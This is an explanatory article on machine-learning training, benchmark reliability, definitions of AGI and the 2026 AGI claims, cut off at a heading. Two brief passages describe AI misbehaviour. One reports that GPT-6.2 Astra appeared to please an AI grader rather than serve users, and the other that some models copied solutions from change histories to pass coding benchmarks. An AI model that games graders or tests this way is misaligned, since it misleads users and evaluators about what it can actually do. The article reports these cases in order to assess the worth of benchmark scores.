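# The limits of current machine learning, expert opinion on the path to general AI, and how far to trust forecasts

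## How current AI systems are trained and tested

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, engineers build programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. The best-known AI systems of 2026, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built on very large neural networks, which developers train first on text and then on tasks. These systems write software, solve hard mathematical problems and operate computers. Researchers disagree about whether, and how soon, the same methods can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Following that debate requires knowing how the systems work and how much their test scores are worth.

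The leading models of November and December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on 26 November. Mowshowitz (2026) still called Astra the latest frontier model on 3 December in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter.

### From a body of text to an agent

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that combines input numbers with other numbers, called weights, to produce output numbers. A model is a network with its weights fixed, ready for use. In a language model, the input represents text split into short units called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next.

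Training begins with pretraining. The network's weights start random, so its first predictions are worthless. The developer runs a passage from an enormous body of text through the network, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable, then repeats the process with the next passage. Nobody enters facts or grammar directly, but a network that gives a high probability to the right ending of "The capital of Mongolia is" has stored the answer in some form. The same is true of computer code, contracts and proofs.

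The usual measure for this stage is perplexity, where lower is better. If a model gave probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N tokens that occur in a test text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options each time. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models (models after pretraining) over time and proposed it as a way to track progress.

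Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The developer gives the model tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks each one, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that whatever the successful attempts had in common becomes more likely. The method scales well because no human has to write out solutions. However, it needs a checker, and the weights move towards whatever the checker rewards. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, and that this may differ from what the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for an earlier model in the series, attributes that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning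 and alignment, which means training and other methods that bring a model's behaviour into line with what people intend.

The weights are fixed after training, but a developer can still get better answers by using more computation when the model runs. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. Each token of that working takes another pass through the same network, and later passes can build on what earlier ones produced. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 43 on its composite index at the lowest reasoning setting and 57 at the highest.

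An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, do research on the web, and install and test software this way. Agents can also start other agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of one experiment with its own product, in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a trial version of an operating system from scratch. According to the company, the model directed more than 1,000 other agents over eight days, and the result boots on a laptop.

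### Weights and context

People often confuse the two ways information can get into these systems. Training changes the model's weights, while typing into a chat or giving an agent a folder of documents changes only the context window, which is the text and other input the model can take into account at one time. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, which is enough for several long books.

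Suppose a law firm gives a model its 300-page office manual. The model can now answer questions about the manual well, but its weights have not changed. When the session ends, the model keeps nothing from the manual, and the next employee who opens a new session has to supply it again. An agent can partly get around this by saving notes to a file and loading them later, though the notes also come back as context. The developer could instead train the model further on the manual, which would change the weights and make the contents available in every later session without loading anything.

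When someone says a model "learned" something during a conversation with one of today's products, the information is nearly always just in the model's context.

### Benchmarks, harnesses and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testing an agent on one also requires a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The score depends on both the model and the harness. In results that Mowshowitz quotes, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another.

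Careful testers therefore treat the harness as part of the experiment. Before publishing its own coding results, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its setup by reproducing numbers that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this check and the faults CAIS found and fixed in the testing framework. Company comparisons are often less controlled. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two models ran at different reasoning settings and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113.

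Benchmark percentages are also hard to translate into practical terms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled human, run a model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (or, for a stricter measure, 80% of the time). A time horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. The hour refers to the person's working time, and the model may well finish in minutes.

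The unit depends on the kind of tasks used to define it. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a test with mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out much of the mess of real work. METR also has difficulty measuring the top of the range. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

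### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers the whole period since GPT-4, because old benchmarks become too easy and early models would have scored close to zero on the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, which it publishes as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

The index compares models in much the same way that examiners compare students who took different exams. In its basic form, the statistical framework behind the index assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This allows the index to compare two models that share no tests,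 provided that a chain of overlapping tests connects them. A benchmark on which every model scores near 100% has little effect on the ranking of the top models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

The scale has no natural unit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. A rise from 150 to 165 therefore does not correspond to a 10% increase in any quantity.

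The table lists some of the models that held the record, with values up to June 2026 from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
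| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

The last two values come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2. The last two values are not strictly comparable with the rest because Epoch AI changed its statistical method in the autumn, though the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Estimates also shift between editions. Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166.

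Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. The earlier rate is less certain because it rests partly on data from before 2023, which Epoch AI treats as highly uncertain. In a later analysis, Epoch AI leaves those years out and separates models by type. It estimates 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Both analyses show the pace roughly doubling at about the time when laboratories turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these methods caused the speedup, but doesn't prove it.

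Progress may have sped up again. The trend line for reasoning models reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the line, near the top of that interval and equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but add that it is just one data point.

A single number also hides differences that matter to users. Lee showed that when GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

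### How a good score can mislead

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about two years. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the problem was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then determine whether the fix is correct. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, while others check that nothing else has broken.

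By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned. One task required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

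Those percentages apply only to a sample of 138 hard tasks, but 59.4% of that sample is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If none of those 82 could be passed by working from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be around 84%. The leading models were already within a few points of that.

Models could also pass some of these tasks for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and placed it in roughly the right release of the software. This information was not in the context window, but the model had learned it in training because the training data included the projects and their release notes, which are public.

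To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or details of the task word for word, in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID number. GPT-5 could see the answers during the questioning and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

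OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but that recommendation did not last either. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, from which the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The estimate is a compromise between two reviews. AI agents supervised by humans marked 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

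The reviewers found that some of this benchmark's tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. They also found vague or misleading prompts. The top-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

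Epoch AI, which sells no models, also rates the older benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*), so the criticism does not rest only on OpenAI, whose own products compete on these tests. The problem also extends beyond programming. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced eight further benchmark reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. One gave a clean verdict, three found flaws, and four could not reach a judgment because the benchmarks had not published enough information.

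Testers can guard against prior knowledge by using material too new to have been in the training data. Epoch AI researchers Mantell and Stewart tested GPT-6 Astra on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old and much discussed online, and on its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, the model won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two rates are not comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Mantell and Stewart reasonably conclude that the model's results in the original did not come from prior knowledge alone.

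A composite index reduces the effect of any one benchmark's faults, but it cannot measure what none of its benchmarks test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its composite index, the ECI.

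## What "more general AI" means

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), he meant systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently coined the term in 2001. Neither man supplied a test for AGI, and people have since set very different thresholds for it.

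Part of the confusion comes from conflating how general a system is with how well it performs, which Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Most definitions of AGI require some generality and some performance, but they differ on how much of each.

### Definitions by work

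AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked AI researchers about two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people.

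The definitions of HLMI and full automation are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks, yet the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. Both definitions include physical work, so excellent software with clumsy robots would not be enough. Both also consider cost, so a machine that did everything better than people but at twice the cost would not qualify. Neither requires a single general system, and a vast collection of specialised machines, each able to do only its own job, would satisfy either definition.

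The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a panel of AI experts, defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding standard, because software that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not qualify if it were a mediocre editor.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter requires less breadth: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The threshold could therefore move even if the machines stayed the same. Johnson also asks why economic value should define general intelligence when it leaves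 out qualities such as care and ethical judgement.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered an even simpler criterion, $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects it because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. The criterion once had a practical use because reaching AGI would have triggered a clause in the two companies' agreement. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that a fixed term has replaced that clause.

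### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors define AGI by cognitive ability rather than economic impact. They count a system as AGI if its abilities "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. It places one general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

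The definition uses ten abilities adapted from the theory's broad ones. Each is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI. The points for each ability are split among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. There is no fixed set of questions, so graders use the best tests available for each skill and judge whether the system has it. Two graders can therefore reach different totals.

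| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters through to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines cannot solve | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2% | 4% |
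| Long-term memory storage | Lasting learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but no higher on memory storage. People can easily pass the tests for this ability, which include summarising the ending of a draft they read yesterday and formatting a balance sheet by a standard agreed on earlier in the week. Neither model had lasting storage. A long context window can hide this gap for a while, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard that as an inefficient workaround that fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

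These scores are out of date, since the leading models have moved far beyond GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, and no official score for a newer model appears to have come out since. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note added later, he said that newer models had made him more confident. A model cannot reach his threshold without progress on memory, because a system with no lasting storage scores at most 90%.

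### Objections to the score

The best argument against equal weights is that a system could forget everything overnight and still get an AGI score of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the way the scores combine. If the ten scores are s₁, …, s₁₀, he computes

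AGIₚ = ((1/10) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores count for more. Scores of 90 and 10 combine to 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58%, the average of its scores in his version, to 24%.

The correction goes in a sensible direction, because strong mathematics does not make up for missing memory. But the range of p is a choice, just as the weights were. A single zero score makes the result zero for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's 16% at p = 0 therefore depends on the number he picks. On his measure, a system with nine perfect scores and no lasting memory would get about 38%.

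Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten human abilities is incomplete. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychological literature, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills on purpose, to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs.

A test that works for people also may not measure the same thing in a machine. A vocabulary test is evidence of a person's general ability because people with large vocabularies tend to be stronger in other abilities too. A language model may have a large vocabulary for a different reason. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) found that language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not predict their rankings on matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite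 directions. Sexism and racism are attitudes, not abilities, so this evidence bears only indirectly on the ten-ability score. According to the paper, the human taxonomy is still useful for keeping a set of tests from relying on one familiar format.

It helps that the definition's ten domains come from a list psychologists drew up for other purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing the domains in advance, which prevents a developer from choosing the ones its model is good at. But covering ten domains is different from coping with unfamiliar situations, and the definition doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a human to prompt it at every step.

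Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, keep the comparison with humans but want to base it on proper measurements. They have their own list of ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The human sample would be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and each system would get a percentile for every faculty instead of one overall score. This is still a plan. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and several faculties don't have good tests yet.

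### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks depart from both. On this view, high performance alone is not intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his reasoning that a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general ability to reason.

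Two programs might play a new card game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. A benchmark that measures only final skill would give them the same score, but the first is far more intelligent under Chollet's definition.

The definition sets no threshold for AGI, so it can be used to rank systems but not, by itself, to determine when AGI has arrived. It also leaves out whether a system is useful now. Applying it requires deciding how to count pretraining. Language models look very inefficient if the text of the internet counts as experience. But if that text counts as prior knowledge, roughly as evolution does for humans, a model that learns a new puzzle in a few attempts looks efficient, though Chollet would still ask how new the puzzle was.

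### Three imagined systems

A system can meet one definition of general AI and fail another, depending on its strengths. Three hypothetical systems show this. The first, the prover, proves theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove but remembers nothing from one day to the next. The second, the clerk, does any office job better than 90% of professionals but cannot handle objects. The third, the apprentice, has average human ability at everything, including physical work, and learns any new job to an average standard in a week.

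| Definition | Prover | Clerk | Apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | No | No: physical tasks | No: average is not better |
| Full automation of labour | No | No: physical occupations | No: average is not better |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Depends on the share of office work | No |
| $100 billion in profit | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 100% score from Hendrycks and colleagues | No: 90% at most | Probably | No: average is too low |
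| Above the human median in all ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues | No: memory and learning | Doubtful: one faculty includes movement | Borderline |
| Chollet's learning efficiency (no pass mark) | Theorems alone prove little | Depends on how it learned the jobs | Strong |

The prover resembles the AI of late 2026 more than the other two do, and it does badly on every test except the profit test. Its theorems would not raise its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

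The apprentice fails every definition that requires better-than-human work. But if it cost less to run than a worker's wage, an employer could make thousands of copies and have them trained for almost any job within a week. Anyone worried about employment would want to know about the apprentice well before HLMI. The clerk best fits the common idea of AGI, but whether it qualifies depends mainly on whether the definition includes physical work.

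### The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Early in 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI already existed. R&D World reports that he was defining AGI as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used a stricter definition, competence at almost any intellectual task done on a computer, and considered himself "70 to 80% there". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* adds that the physicist who invented the term had also recently said AGI was here.

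The claims became bolder when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and said elsewhere that he personally thought "we're there". According to Huxiu, when he was asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a guiding idea. On 6 September Huang posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the ten-ability definition, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

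Marcus was right about the missing definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) confirms that neither Huang's nor Brockman's September statement named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, an association of AGI researchers, also notes that the proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI announced within days of the release, came from a stronger internal model. Results from several systems do not show that any one of them is general. Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up a test of ten very different tasks, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, meaning AI far above human level, than of AGI.

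The sceptics didn't share a definition either. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. By his definition, one such failure would be enough to show that Astra is not AGI. Johnson rejected the claim because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The foundation behind ARC-AGI saw Astra's high score as progress towards generalisation but did not call the model AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

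Two people who define AGI differently can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI has not arrived, contrary to Huxiu's argument that a real arrival would end the debate.

The date given for AGI's arrival depends heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They argued that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that the range of possible tasks becomes open-ended. Agüera y Arcas's definition requires generality but hardly any particular level of ability. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far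 less reading, which is close to Chollet's view. Ben Goertzel, whose book popularised the term, found that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gives the most carefully stated verdict on a newer model. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer, which excludes most whole jobs. He gave Claude Fable 5.2 varied projects. In one, it found a research question in entrepreneurship, collected public data and wrote a paper that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and cut nothing. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" AGI. It did well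 on most of the projects but had gaps in taste and judgement that it did not detect. Readers can see what would change his verdict, but it is one experienced user's impression of a handful of projects.

By November, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their companies' earnings calls, about a month after President Trump ordered federal agencies to do the same, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, though El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

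Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there were still no cars able to drive themselves under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. Because his examples were driving and robots, his objection applies fully to HLMI but has little force against definitions that exclude physical work. The 20-hour comparison is about learning efficiency, which again depends on what counts as training. One reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) pointed out that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training.

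## What counts as a limit of machine learning

When LeCun pointed out in November 2026 that no car could yet drive itself under all conditions, he was describing what AI systems could not do at the time. Listeners often take such a remark to mean that today's methods will never produce such a car, or even that no machine ever could. These three claims each need separate evidence.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

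The most modest claim is that current systems fail at some task. To support it, a tester has to run the best available models with a suitable harness, give them more than one attempt, and make sure that a competent person could pass. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks showed how easily a test can fail the last condition. The result also needs a date, because it can soon become outdated. By August 2026, Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, though Anthropic reported that Claude had produced a lesser result along the way. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude.

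Some weaknesses are shrinking at a known rate. Establishing the rate takes several measurements by the same method, using a test on which the best models still score well below full marks. Projecting the trend forward also takes a reason to think the rate will hold. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites, for example, METR's finding that time horizons on software tasks were doubling about every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach by 2030. A working month is about 160 hours, so a model with a time horizon of one hour needs log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 doublings. That takes a little over four years at seven months per doubling but less than two and a half at four months, so the accuracy of the projected date depends on how accurately the rate was measured.

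The claim that the present method cannot remove a weakness is much stronger. Flat scores across successive models support it, but it also needs an explanation of why more data, computing power or training tasks would not help. The lack of lasting memory is a good candidate for such a weakness. GPT-5 scored no better on lasting memory than GPT-4, and models lack it because their weights stay fixed during use. But a developer could retrain the model every night on the day's sessions, so anyone who says the method cannot provide lasting memory has to say whether this would count as the same method.

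Only a mathematical proof or a law of physics can establish a limit on every possible machine. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could use it to build a second program that takes any program's code, predicts whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible. The proof applies to every computer, however intelligent its software, and to a person following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, so a limit that people share does not prevent a machine from meeting them.

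People often use evidence for a modest claim to support a stronger one. For example, a model's failure in December is good evidence about that model at the time, but weak evidence about what the same training method could produce in two years, unless somebody explains why further training would not help.

### The abilities experts name as missing

AISI reviewed the literature, held a workshop, and asked experts inside and outside the institute what limitations separate today's language models from AI that could automate most cognitive labour. The full report identifies eight limitations, and the summary describes six of them. AISI mainly interviewed people who think that scaling language models (building them with more data and computing power) may be enough to reach AGI, and it warns that the report does not represent the full spectrum of expert opinion.

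Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, gave his own list in a January 2025 interview. People who doubt that scaling is enough tend to name research problems that were already old before language models existed. The table's last column gives a typical sceptical list.

| Missing ability | AISI's interviews | Hassabis | Sceptics of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks and planning | Tasks that take people a long time | Hierarchical planning | Hierarchical planning |
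| Reliability | Yes | Consistent performance across tasks | Yes |
| Learning on the job | Adaptability | Long-term memory | Continual learning |
| Original ideas | Insights of scientific value | Inventing hypotheses | |
| Work that is hard to check | Yes | | |
| Messy real surroundings | Yes | | |
| Reasoning | | Yes | |
| Learning from few examples | | | Yes |
| Coping with the unfamiliar | | | Yes |
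| Learning from video | | | Yes |

Planning, reliability and learning on the job appear in all three columns, in different wording. That agreement carries some weight because the people behind the lists disagree about nearly everything else. Insiders have worried about reliability for years. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said he did not expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, poor reliability would be the most likely reason.

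Two people can list the same missing ability, and both be right that today's models lack it, but mean different things. Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away when he gave his list, so he was naming work to be done. A sceptic who lists continual learning usually means that the current method cannot provide it and that nobody knows how long the missing research will take.

Hassabis's list also shows how such lists become outdated. He named reasoning as a missing attribute in January 2025, when the first reasoning models were a few months old. The change since then is easiest to document in mathematics.

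### Mathematics: from test questions to open problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, or two to three problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

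The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but most of the rise must be real. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the other 58% would have been solvable, and the best model of July 2025 solved only 5%.

Open problems are a harder test than benchmark problems, whose answers are already known, but the early claims about them were shaky. In late 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the model had found overlooked solutions on the internet. The company Harmonic then announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, open for more than 30 years, in about six hours. A proof checker confirmed the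 result, but the proof did not settle the question that people had in mind. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, pointed out that the system had solved the easier of two versions. According to Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and without it the answer followed from a known theorem.

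### What "checked in Lean" means

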